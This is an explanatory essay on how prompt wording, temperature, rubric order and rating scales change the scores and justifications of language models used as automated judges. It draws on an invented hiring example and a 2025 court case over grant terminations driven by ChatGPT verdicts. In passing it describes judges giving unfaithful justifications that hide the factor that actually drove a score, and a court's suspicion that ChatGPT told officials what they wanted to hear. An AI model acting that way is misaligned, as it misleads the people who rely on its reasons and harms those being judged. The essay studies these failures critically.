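# How prompt wording changes the scores and justifications that language models give in automated decisions

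## How a language model's score and justification enter an automated decision

A large language model is a program that continues text. If someone gives it an essay and asks for a mark out of ten, it will write a mark, and if they also ask for a reason, it will write one. Organisations now use these models to score job applications, essays, loan files and online posts. A model used this way is called a judge, and researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The term refers to how a model is used, so an ordinary chatbot is a judge whenever someone asks it to score something.

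Using language models to score text took off around 2023 among people who build the models and had thousands of free-text answers to grade. Human raters were slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics mostly counted the words an answer shared with a reference text. A strong model could read an answer and return a score in seconds, and a new task needed only a new instruction. The same convenience makes language models attractive for decisions about people. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* lists hiring, health, law and civic engagement among the areas where models increasingly make decisions.

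Some of these uses have safeguards. In a randomised trial of AI-written summaries for neurosurgery outpatients, four judges scored each summary from 0 to 10, and a score below 7 was supposed to trigger a rewrite. Physicians then compared the delivered summaries with the source documents. Other uses have almost no safeguards, as a federal court in New York found in 2026 when it examined how US officials had cancelled more than 1,400 research grants.

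### An invented employer

In an invented example, an employer receives 200 applications for a logistics coordinator post. Someone in the personnel department has written a prompt template, which is a fixed instruction with a gap for inserting an application. The template describes the post, gives a rubric (a written description of what each score from 1 to 5 means), and asks for a score and a two-sentence reason.

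For each applicant, a program pastes the application into the gap in the prompt and sends the whole text to the model. The model might reply with a score of 3, followed by two sentences about the applicant's limited experience with inventory software. A second program searches the reply for the score and compares it with the cut-off. The employer invites everyone at 4 or above and rejects the rest. The reply goes into a log.

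The employer also has a rule that only job-related criteria may count. In the policy check, a compliance officer reads the justifications in the log to confirm that the screening followed this rule. Inventory software is plainly job-related, so the officer passes the file.

A program uses the model's score and ignores the justification, which a person reads after the score has already had its effect. Nothing in this arrangement forces the justification to match the score.

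Extracting the score can fail, because a model may answer "3 or 4" or put the number in the middle of a paragraph. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) therefore first tests whether models and prompts produce well-formed output. Only those that pass go on to tests of correct verdicts, then of reliability across prompts, and finally of the quality of the explanations.

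The employer's judge uses pointwise scoring, which means it sees one application at a time and scores it against the rubric. The alternative is pairwise choice, in which the judge sees two applications and picks the better one. Pairwise verdicts tend to be steadier, but the order and labels of the two options affect them. Padolsey found that models picked the option labelled "Response B" about 61% of the time, pooled over eight models. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count a win only when the same candidate wins twice. Comparing every pair of 200 applicants this way takes 39,800 calls to the model, two for each of the 19,900 pairs. Pairwise choice also produces only a ranking, so the best of a weak field still comes first, and the employer can't apply a rule such as "invite at 4 or above". An employer who wants a fixed standard more or less has to use pointwise scoring, where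 the judge has no second candidate for comparison and relies on the template to define a 4.

### The grant terminations of 2025

A real pipeline much like this one ran in March 2025 at the National Endowment for the Humanities, the US federal agency that funds humanities research. Its operators came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body within the Executive Office of the President. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), the judge in the resulting lawsuit, reconstructed the pipeline from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

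Justin Fox, a DOGE official, took short grant descriptions from an agency spreadsheet and asked ChatGPT the same question about each one: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He requested answers of fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. The American Council of Learned Societies, a plaintiff that has published the exhibits, counts 1,162 descriptions. Its copy of the prompt has an additional sentence forbidding the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and conceded that he was unsure how it interpreted the term. He combined the answers with agency staff's ratings in a spreadsheet, which labeled ChatGPT's explanations "DEI Rationale". The list went to the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, and termination notices went out in early April.

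One of the grants supported a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", and its explanation only restated the description and added "#DEI". The reply went into the spreadsheet even though it was well over 120 characters long and contained the words "This description", which broke two of Fox's formatting rules if he used the prompt as ACLS gives it.

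McMahon suspects that ChatGPT detected what the officials were looking for and gave it to them. Her evidence is that the rationales are weak, which is suggestive but not a test. The prompt's wording, which she also discusses, could be a more mundane explanation, because "relate at all" is a very low bar that a description mentioning culture or identity will often clear.

McDonald's review was the closest thing in the case to a policy check. He did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and he treated them as reasons. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that a grant should continue if its rationale made clear that the project had no DEI component. Fox and his colleague rejected this recommendation. McDonald later agreed under oath that several rationales did not support their verdicts, and he said that one "mischaracterizes the grant". McMahon ruled for the grantees on constitutional grounds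 and because DOGE had no statutory authority to cancel the grants. SDNY Blog, a law blog that covers the court, quotes her finding that there was no "meaningful review of whether that rationale made sense".

The case is better evidence of how a model's justification is used in a decision than of how its verdict affects the outcome. McMahon found that officials used the rationales, along with keyword searches and award dates, to select grants. But only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, so at most a few dozen projects can have been saved because ChatGPT answered "No".

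### Tokens, temperature and repeated runs

Would ChatGPT have given the same answers on a second run? That depends on how a model produces text. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a number $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. The operator can usually set the temperature, $T$. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the most probable tokens. At $T=0$ the formula is undefined, and by convention the software takes the most probable token.

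Suppose the invented employer's judge is about to write the score, and at $T=1$ the probabilities are 40% for a 3, 55% for a 4 and 5% for a 5. The applicant scores at least 4, and so gets an invitation, in 60% of runs. At $T=0.5$ this rises to about 66%. At $T=0$ the judge writes a 4 every time, so the applicant always gets an invitation. The application is still just as borderline, but repeated runs at $T=0$ no longer show it.

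Lowering the temperature makes judges more repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges given the identical prompt repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often the verdict changed on an unchanged case. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut this rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, whose rate on one of the 29 questions was still 50% at temperature 0.

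Those models are small and old, but some newer and larger ones still have the problem. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models re-score 15 items from Thai bar-exam essays three times each at temperature 0. It reports Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Claude 4.6 Opus reached 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. Fifteen items are too few to give the exact values much weight, but the study shows that temperature 0 does not guarantee identical scores.

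The output can still vary even though the software no longer draws anything at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces most of this remaining variation to server load. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Other users' requests can therefore slightly change the probabilities the model computes for a prompt. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and all the text that follows then builds on a different word.

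Thinking Machines sent one open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the arithmetic routines were rewritten so that batch size did not affect their results, all 1,000 responses were identical. The rewritten routines were slower. A separate test job took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 on the best deterministic version. Organisations that rent a model on someone else's servers usually cannot make this change themselves.

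*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) re-ran its marking of 1,151 structured answers at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8 and found almost the same average error as at 0. This is reassuring for a school that wants to know its average marking error, but less so for a pupil near a grade boundary, because individual marks can change even when the average error over a thousand answers stays the same.

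### What the model writes before and after the score

A language model generates each token based on the text so far, so an explanation can affect the score only if the explanation comes first. Fox asked ChatGPT for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have contributed to the "Yes".

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) uses the opposite order. Its judges, which check whether personnel software has followed its instructions, return a structured record with the question, then a justification, then the answer. The justification comes early enough to influence the answer, but testing is needed to show whether it does.

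Reasoning text is whatever a model writes before it gives its score. A justification is text offered as the reason for the score, wherever it appears. In Shergadwala's format, the same sentences are both, and he calls them "reasoning". Fox's format has a justification but no visible reasoning text. Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning text, which the provider may hide or the pipeline may discard, then a score, then a short justification. The compliance officer at the invented employer would see only the justification.

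The order of the score and justification also affects repeatability. If the score is the third token of the reply, tiny numerical differences have little room to build up before it. If it comes after 500 tokens of reasoning, two runs can diverge at any of those tokens. The Feynman texts were identical for a hundred tokens before they diverged. Justifications probably vary more between runs than scores do because they are longer.

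### Five properties

When someone calls an automated score "reliable", they may mean any of several things. At the invented employer they look like this:

1. The score is repeatable. The same application in the same template gets a 3 today and a 3 tomorrow.
2. The score is stable under rewording. It stays at 3 when someone in personnel rewrites "rate this application" as "assess how suitable this applicant is", meaning the same thing.
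3. The justification is repeatable. If the officer sends the file through again, the reason is still inventory software, and not a lack of supervisory experience.
4. The justification is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that actually changed the score. Suppose that the applicant has a two-year gap for childcare and that the judge would have written a 4 without it. The remark about inventory software may be perfectly true, and the file still passes the policy check, but the gap is what cost the applicant the interview.
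5. The score is accurate. A competent recruiter who read the application with care would also have given it a 3.

None of these properties guarantees another. A judge that gives every applicant a 3 with the same stock sentence is perfectly repeatable and unaffected by rewording, but it is useless. Shergadwala measures the repeatability of verdicts and justifications separately because a judge can return "No" twenty times out of twenty and cite different evidence each time. Faithfulness is an unstated assumption of the employer's policy check, and it is also the hardest property to observe, because a faithful justification and an unfaithful one can have identical wording.

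Repeatable scores can still be wrong, although accuracy is the property that people most often infer from repeatability. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested that inference on essay scoring with 11 judges. Between 38% and 100% of the variation between a judge's repeat runs came from the chosen temperature of 0.7, so an operator can make scores much more consistent by changing that one setting. But the judges' average severity hardly changed with temperature. The paper describes them as "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". Averaging more runs makes the estimate of a judge's score more precise but does not correct this error.

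In the physics marking, the average error was about 0.11 when the prompt included a correct solution, about 0.19 when it included none, and about 0.36 when it included a false one, compared with 0.051 between human markers. Within each of these conditions, the result barely changed with temperature. So an operator who had pasted in the wrong answer key could have re-run the batch and seen nothing wrong.

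## How rewording the instruction changes the score

If someone in the invented employer's personnel department rewords the prompt template without meaning to change the task, some applicants may get a different score, even though the rubric, the applications and the model stay the same. This is because the probability of each score depends on the exact words of the instruction.

### From wording to score

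When the judge is about to write its score, it assigns a probability to each of the tokens from "1" to "5". Say that for one applicant, under the original template, these probabilities are 0.01, 0.04, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.05. At temperature 0 the applicant gets a 4. The mean score, which weights each score by its probability, is a little lower:

$$1(0.01)+2(0.04)+3(0.40)+4(0.50)+5(0.05)=3.54$$

The model computes slightly different probabilities from the reworded template because the input text is different. Training encourages models to treat synonymous instructions alike, but nothing in the calculation forces the numbers to match. Suppose the new wording raises the log-odds of a 3 against a 4, $\ln(p_3/p_4)$, by 0.4 and changes nothing else. The log-odds rise from $\ln(0.40/0.50)$, or about −0.22, to about +0.18. The two scores still have a combined probability of 0.90, but the 3 now has about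 0.49 and the 4 about 0.41. At temperature 0 the applicant now gets a 3 instead of a 4, although the mean falls only to about 3.45.

The applicant lost a whole point because the model had rated a 4 only slightly more likely than a 3, and the new wording reversed their order. If the original probabilities had been 0.05 for a 3 and 0.90 for a 4, the same rewording would have left the 4 with about 0.88, and the score would not have changed. Rewording therefore mostly affects borderline cases, meaning those where the model gives two scores similar probabilities. A recruiter may not consider the same applicants borderline.

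The log of a typical pipeline has no trace of any of this, because it stores only the score. As *TrustJudge* (2025) points out, very different probability distributions can have the same most likely score. An applicant with a 0.96 probability of a 4 and an applicant with a 0.50 probability of a 4 both go into the log as a 4. Yes/no verdicts lose even more. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) recovers what is missing by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict, such as "Yes" and "YES". If the total is $P_Y$ for the "Yes" tokens and $P_N$ for the "No" tokens, the judge's probability of a "Yes" is

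$$\frac{P_Y}{P_Y+P_N}$$

In the spreadsheet of humanities grants, a "Yes" with a probability of 0.51 would have looked exactly like a "Yes" with a probability of 0.99.

If their provider reveals token probabilities, operators can use the probability-weighted mean of the possible scores instead of the most likely score, and some evidence suggests they should. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models judge pairs of answers where people had already picked the better one. In 92 of 120 comparisons between the two methods, the mean matched the human choice more often than the most likely score did. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately on a nine-point scale, without writing any reasoning, using the mean raised its accuracy on one test set from 84.0% to 88.0%. Part of the gain comes from the 17% of pairs in which the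 most likely score was the same for both answers.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether the mean is more stable than the most likely score when the wording changes. The arithmetic above suggests that it should be, at least while the probability is spread over several scores. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, the spread of its probabilities shrank by more than half, and the mean of such a narrow distribution hardly differs from the most likely score.

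### Two templates and ten questions

A simple way to look for an effect of wording is to ask the same question in two ways and count the changed verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* did this as a small addition to a study of repeated trials. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers to a question 50 times, for 29 questions. The paper defines the flip rate as the share of trials that did not return the most common verdict:

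$$\text{FR}=1-\frac{\max(n_A,n_B,n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

At temperature 1, the flip rate averaged a little under 14% for both models, but its distribution across questions was skewed. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, while eight of the 29 questions had a flip rate above 20%. The highest was 56%, which is possible because the judges could also declare a tie. Fourteen of the questions were nearly stable, averaging 2.9% across the two models, and the other fifteen averaged 23.6%. This is about what one would expect from the probabilities. The paper deliberately used pairs of answers that were close in quality, and when the judges scored the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the flips may be due to order rather than chance.

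The paper tested wording on ten of the questions, running each of two templates 20 times per question and model. One template began "You are an impartial judge" and the other "Please act as a fair and unbiased evaluator". The most common verdict differed between the templates on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper's headline figure of 25% comes from these 5 cases out of 20.

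Ten questions are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if the 20 cases were independent, a 95% interval around 25% would run from about 11% to 47%. They aren't independent, because both models answered the same ten questions. The second template also included step-by-step instructions that the first one lacked, so it changed the procedure as well as the wording.

The more serious problem is that the test has no control for chance. When the judge is almost equally likely to give either verdict, two batches of 20 trials with the same template can produce different majorities. In the paper's own simulation, the less stable questions needed 15 trials for the majority to match the 50-trial verdict 90% of the time. Some of the five changes may therefore have been due to chance rather than wording.

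### JudgeSense

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built the missing control into their design. They sent each item to the same judge four times, twice with one template and twice with a paraphrase. Comparing verdicts across the two templates gives the paraphrase agreement, and comparing each template's verdict with its own repeat gives the repeat agreement. The cost of rewording is the difference:

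$$\Delta\text{JSS}=\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}-\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of pairs in which the two verdicts are the same, whether or not they are right. A difference of −0.10 means that rewording changed ten more verdicts per hundred than repetition alone did.

The benchmark has 880 items with existing human labels. Judges say whether a statement is true (250 items), rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 (250), choose the passage more relevant to a query (250), and choose the better of two responses (130). Each task has five templates, and each item uses two of them. The wordings are very similar. For example, one factuality template reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and another reads "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

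The current paper replaces a version that Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew after review. The withdrawn version had 75 items typed into the code, although it described them as coming from established benchmarks. The correct answer always came first in its pairwise items, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. One factuality template also reversed the meaning of "Yes", so a judge that answered both wordings correctly counted as inconsistent. In the new version, all templates for a task use the same labels with the same meanings, and the pairwise items appear in both orders.

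The new study covers 25 models from eight vendors, all but one of them running at temperature 0. Its pooled results are averages over the judges whose repeat agreement was at least 0.90:

| Task | Verdict | Judges | Average cost of rewording | Gap between most and least affected judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 | 0.270 |
| Factuality | yes or no | 24 | −0.057 | 0.128 |
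| Preference | A or B | 20 | −0.045 | 0.131 |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | −0.034 | 0.122 |

The average effect is negative on all four tasks, but that alone is weak evidence of a problem. Any difference between the probabilities under two templates makes the expected value negative, so a large enough study will always find a negative effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore ask whether the effect is larger than 0.02 in size, or two verdicts per hundred, which they chose as the smallest effect that matters in practice. They acknowledge that they chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

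The result depends on whether models from the same vendor count as independent evidence. Seven of the 25 models come from Alibaba, and models from one vendor share training data and methods, so they are likely to share weaknesses too. If each model counts separately, all four tasks clear the threshold. If the analysis groups models by vendor, only coherence and factuality do. Preference narrowly misses, and relevance misses by a wide margin. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have cleared it.

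An extra 18 changed ratings per hundred is a lot for such minor edits. Much of it comes from the number of possible answers, because a five-point scale has more boundaries for a small shift to cross. When Bellibatlu and colleagues relabelled 4 and 5 as "high" and everything else as "low", the average effect shrank from −0.181 to −0.074. Most of the changes were also between neighbouring scores. The −0.181 figure is still the relevant one for an operator who uses a five-point scale, and a one-point change can matter a great deal near a cut-off. The smaller figure is a better guide to whether coherence ratings are especially unstable, and by that measure they are only slightly less stable than factuality ratings.

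By the same reasoning, yes/no results can hide the effects of rewording. If rewording reduces the probability of a "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.60, the verdict at temperature 0 stays the same and the judge looks stable. Rewording affects relevance judgments least, perhaps because models are consistent when choosing between two passages, or perhaps because, with only two possible answers, many shifts in probability don't change the verdict.

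How much wording matters also depends on the model. On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same rating every time the prompt was identical, but only 67% of the time when the wording changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 99.8% to 79%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 90% to 84%. In the withdrawn version, based on three models from one vendor, Bellibatlu and colleagues claimed that the task matters more than the choice of model. They have dropped that claim because, with 25 models, the two matter about equally.

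Neither larger nor newer models were reliably more stable. For Qwen3, the average change on relevance was −0.032 with 8 billion parameters, −0.004 with 14 billion and −0.036 with 32 billion. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks, while Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, was the least stable. The study includes no OpenAI models and few of the largest models from other companies, so it provides little evidence about the most capable judges.

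It also depends on the paired instructions calling for the same judgement, which nobody has independently checked. The templates are short enough for readers to check this themselves, and most pairs seem equivalent, but a few are arguable. For example, the "better" response to a question is probably also the "stronger" one, but a model could have learned to associate "stronger" with forceful argument.

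### Why a noisy judge can look stable

Subtracting repeat agreement is the right correction for chance, but it limits the measured effect of rewording when a judge's verdicts already vary a great deal on identical prompts, because agreement has little room to fall.

The algebra is short. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities of verdict $k$ under the two templates. Two independent runs, one with each template, agree with probability $\sum_k p_kq_k$. Two runs with the same template agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$ for the first template and $\sum_k q_k^2$ for the second. Subtracting the average of these two gives

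$$\sum_k p_kq_k-\tfrac12\Big(\sum_k p_k^2+\sum_k q_k^2\Big)=-\tfrac12\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2$$

which is the quantity that $\Delta\text{JSS}$ estimates, averaged over items.

For the invented applicant, the measured effect of rewording depends heavily on temperature. At temperature 0, the judge gives a 4 every time with the first template and a 3 every time with the second. Repeat agreement is 1 and paraphrase agreement is 0, so rewording lowers agreement by 1. At temperature 1, two runs agree only about 41% of the time with the same template and about 40.5% of the time with different templates, so rewording lowers agreement by about 0.008. The rewording has exactly the same effect on the model at both temperatures, but that effect is barely measurable at temperature 1.

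One deployment of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating to 63.0% of summaries when the prompt was repeated unchanged and to 62.8% when it was reworded. The judge changed more than a third of its ratings even with an identical prompt, but the difference between the two rates, −0.002, makes it look almost perfectly stable.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found the problem in a pilot, where a wrongly configured setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect. They therefore don't interpret results with repeat agreement below 0.90, which excludes 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task. This rule affects the results it filters, because repeat agreement is part of their calculation. Including the excluded combinations changes the average for coherence from −0.181 to −0.158 and for relevance from −0.034 to −0.039, but none of the main conclusions.

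The software around a model can have the same masking effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, a program that manages the model's calls. The harness sent the items in batches of 50 and gave the researchers no control over temperature. On coherence, repeat agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684 and paraphrase agreement from 0.792 to 0.560. The difference between the two therefore shrank from −0.206 to −0.124, even though the judge had become less consistent on both measures. Anyone testing a judge for sensitivity to wording needs to check repeat agreement first and run the test in the software that will make the decisions.

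### Wordings that differ more

The JudgeSense templates differ very little from each other. Real templates by different people vary more, and the effects seem to grow with that variation. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took established judging prompts and had a model write four paraphrases of each. The paraphrases differed in sentence structure, the role they gave the judge and how they described the required output. Five models then judged material from 12 datasets at a temperature close to zero.

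The study measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Five runs of the same prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. With five different wordings, kappa fell sharply, to 0.24 according to the paper's text or 0.40 according to the average in its main results table.

The models' sensitivity to wording would mean less if people were equally sensitive. In the study, ten freelance annotators rated material using the same reworded instructions, and their kappa was 0.80. Earlier research with human annotators, which Subasic and colleagues cite, found that rewording the guidelines lowered agreement by about 0.1.

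The effect of rewording varies widely between tasks and models, and in a few cases there is almost none. When Kimi K2.5 judged whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied, its kappa was 0.90, about the same as when the same instruction was repeated. GPT-oss-120B reached 0.85 when judging whether an answer was correct. Agreement was generally lower on open-ended questions about the quality of a response, which are closer to the invented employer's question.

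Yes/no tasks again looked more consistent than they were. Identical verdicts were more common on these tasks (32%) than on tasks with more possible scores (14%). But two judges choosing between two labels often agree by chance. Corrected for this, agreement was lower on the yes/no tasks (0.21) than on the others (0.28).

Some of this instability may be legitimate, because the paraphrases don't always mean exactly the same thing as the originals. One paraphrase changes the question from whether a response is "understandable" to whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal notice might be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge could correctly answer "Yes" to the first question and "No" to the second. Three annotators compared the prompts and rated them 76 out of 100 on average for whether they set the same task, which is high but leaves room for some real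 differences in meaning. JudgeSense makes a stronger case that its wordings are equivalent, and it reports smaller effects. However, the two studies use different measures, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from differences in meaning.

Nothing predicted which wordings would be safe to use in a template. Pairs of prompts with more similar meanings, as measured by a separate language model, did not produce more consistent verdicts. No wording was best across datasets, and no feature of the wording, such as giving the judge a role, consistently improved agreement across models. Subasic and colleagues recommend combining verdicts from several wordings.

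Subasic and colleagues also say that newer models have the same problem, but their evidence is thin. They compared the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 and found that the two models agreed well on objective tasks and poorly on summaries. This comparison doesn't measure how much either model's scores depend on wording.

### Is the sensitivity an artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of language models' reported sensitivity to wording comes from crude methods of marking their answers. Many benchmarks score an answer by searching for an exact pattern or by comparing the probabilities of the option letters. If a new template leads a model to write "Fifty years" where the answer key has "50 years", a program that counts matching words gives it only half marks, even though the answer is the same.

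To test whether rigid marking exaggerates the effect of prompt wording, researchers gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each, and marked the answers in two ways. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when a program compared option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each answer with the correct one. Rankings of the four open models also became far more consistent. The two methods gave similar results on mathematics problems, where the conventional marking software already recognised equivalent expressions. This supports the argument that rigid matching caused the variation elsewhere. Three human annotators checked a sample of the answers and mostly agreed with Gemini's marking.

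This is good evidence about the models that answer the questions. It doesn't settle how sensitive a judge is to the wording of its own instructions, because Hua and colleagues varied the templates for the answering models and kept the judging prompt essentially fixed. They got nearly the same results when they replaced the judge with GPT-4o-mini, but they never reworded its instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues also point out that Hua and colleagues compare methods of marking a model's answers, whereas JudgeSense tests the judge that does the marking. Someone has to measure the judge's sensitivity to wording before it replaces the pattern-matching program.

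The task that Hua and colleagues gave their judge was also easy. The judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether another answer matched it. In such cases the probability of the right verdict is probably often close to 1, and the 0.4 shift in the invented example would reduce a probability of 0.99 only to about 0.985. Many more cases are near a tie when a model rates an application or the coherence of a summary without an answer key.

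The marking problem can still affect Bellibatlu and colleagues' results, although they say it can't because their judges choose from a few fixed labels and their parser is strict. The researchers count an answer that the parser can't read as a disagreement, so a template that makes a judge ramble can look like one that changes its verdict. On the relevance task, for example, the parser failed on 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers under one set of templates and 12% under the other, and the apparent effect of rewording was −0.158. The researchers recognise that this figure mostly reflects formatting and leave it out of the pooled result.

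Unreadable answers could still be distorting the relevance average to a lesser degree, since several other judges had between 5% and 10% of them on that task. But they can't explain the result for coherence, where rewording had by far the largest effect, because fewer than 1% of any judge's coherence ratings were unreadable.

The accuracy that Hua and colleagues measure also doesn't show whether rewording the prompt would change the decision on an individual applicant. It is an average over many questions, so it can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Subasic and colleagues found this pattern in language models used as judges. The scores produced by different wordings correlated almost equally well with human ratings, with correlations differing by no more than 0.02, but the individual verdicts often disagreed.

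The human check by Hua and colleagues also shows signs of this. Their annotators looked at answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. People marked the answers, so no rigid matching was involved. For the difficult science questions in the sample, the figure was 48%. These numbers aren't comparable with the JudgeSense results, because 12 templates give an answer many chances to change and there was no repeat run as a baseline. But they do show that wording can change a model's answers to particular questions while barely affecting its average.

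## How the rating scale, the rubric and its order change the score

Besides instructions, the invented employer's prompt template has a scale from 1 to 5, a description of each score, an order for those descriptions, and perhaps a sample application with the score it deserves. Someone tidying the template might list the scores from 5 down to 1, or replace the numbers with letter grades, without expecting to affect the standard. Several studies have changed these parts one at a time, and some scores changed in each study.

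### The order of the rubric

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, started from a template that lists the scores in ascending order, labels them 1 to 5 and has no sample answer. They then changed one of these features at a time and kept the answers under evaluation the same. Five judges scored answers from four existing test sets at temperature 0. On the largest set, BiGGen Bench, with 2,780 answers, these percentages of scores differed from the original template's:

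| Judge | Descending order | Random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Sample answer worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 | 23 | 18 | 17 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 31 | 20 | 20 | 39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29 | 26 | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| Mistral Small | 31 | 28 | 25 | 22 | 35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46 | 35 | 31 | 33 | 36 |

Most of the changes were small. With the rubric in descending order, the GPT-4o scores that changed moved by about 1.2 points on average.

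Li and colleagues report no repeat of the unchanged template, so ordinary variation between runs can't be separated out of the percentages. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does report a repeat, though with other judges. On BiGGen Bench, running the same prompt twice changed the scores of 3% of answers with Gemma 4 31B and 19% with GPT-5 mini. Variation between runs could therefore explain a small part of the changes in the table or most of them.

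In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that order matters. They treat a rubric as a multiple-choice question and test whether the judge favours options in certain positions. Six open models scored material from four datasets, using ten orderings of the same five descriptions. Five orderings rotate the ascending list, for example to 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and five rotate the descending list, so every score appears twice in every position. A judge that ignores position and gives a text a 4 each time will pick each position twice across the ten orderings. Random variation between runs doesn't favour any position. A judge that picks one position much more than 20% of the time must therefore be favouring the position itself.

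Most of the judges favoured options in certain positions, but which positions they favoured depended on the model and occasionally on the material. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the last 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Gemma 3 12B favoured the last option on the summaries but the first on one set of chatbot answers.

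This makes it unlikely that one order suits every judge. Li and colleagues recommend listing the scores in descending order because this usually improved agreement with the reference scores for DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Small. The reference scores came from people for two test sets and from GPT-4.1 for the other two. An ascending rubric ends with 5, so a judge that favours the last position should be too generous, and reversing the list should make it harsher. Reversing the list should make a judge that favours the first position more generous. Xu and colleagues did not directly compare plain ascending and descending lists, and rotations such as 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 are more unusual than either, so their results aren't a strict test of the recommendation.

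Li and colleagues also advise against a random order, which they say tends to lower accuracy for all the judges. But in their own results, GPT-4o's rank correlation with the reference scores rose on three of the four test sets, for example from 0.567 to 0.595 on BiGGen Bench. As with rewording, a large share of GPT-4o's individual scores changed, but its overall agreement with people stayed almost the same.

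An operator can avoid choosing an order by averaging the scores from several. Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders with ten repeats of the ascending order. The balanced average correlated better with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.083, and was never clearly worse. The improvement was mostly in judges with a strong preference for certain positions. Three orders gave about 70% of the gain, whereas repeating a single order ten times gave 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

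Compared with using the ascending template alone, averaging over orders also changed which of four answers to the same prompt scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may come from ties, because repeats of a single order at temperature 0 give mostly whole numbers, so two or more of the four answers can easily share the top score.

Editing the prompt was less effective than averaging. To measure its effect, Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the attraction of score $\ell$ in position $s$ for text $i$ has three parts:

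$$u_{i\ell s}=\gamma_{i\ell}+\beta_\ell+\alpha_s$$

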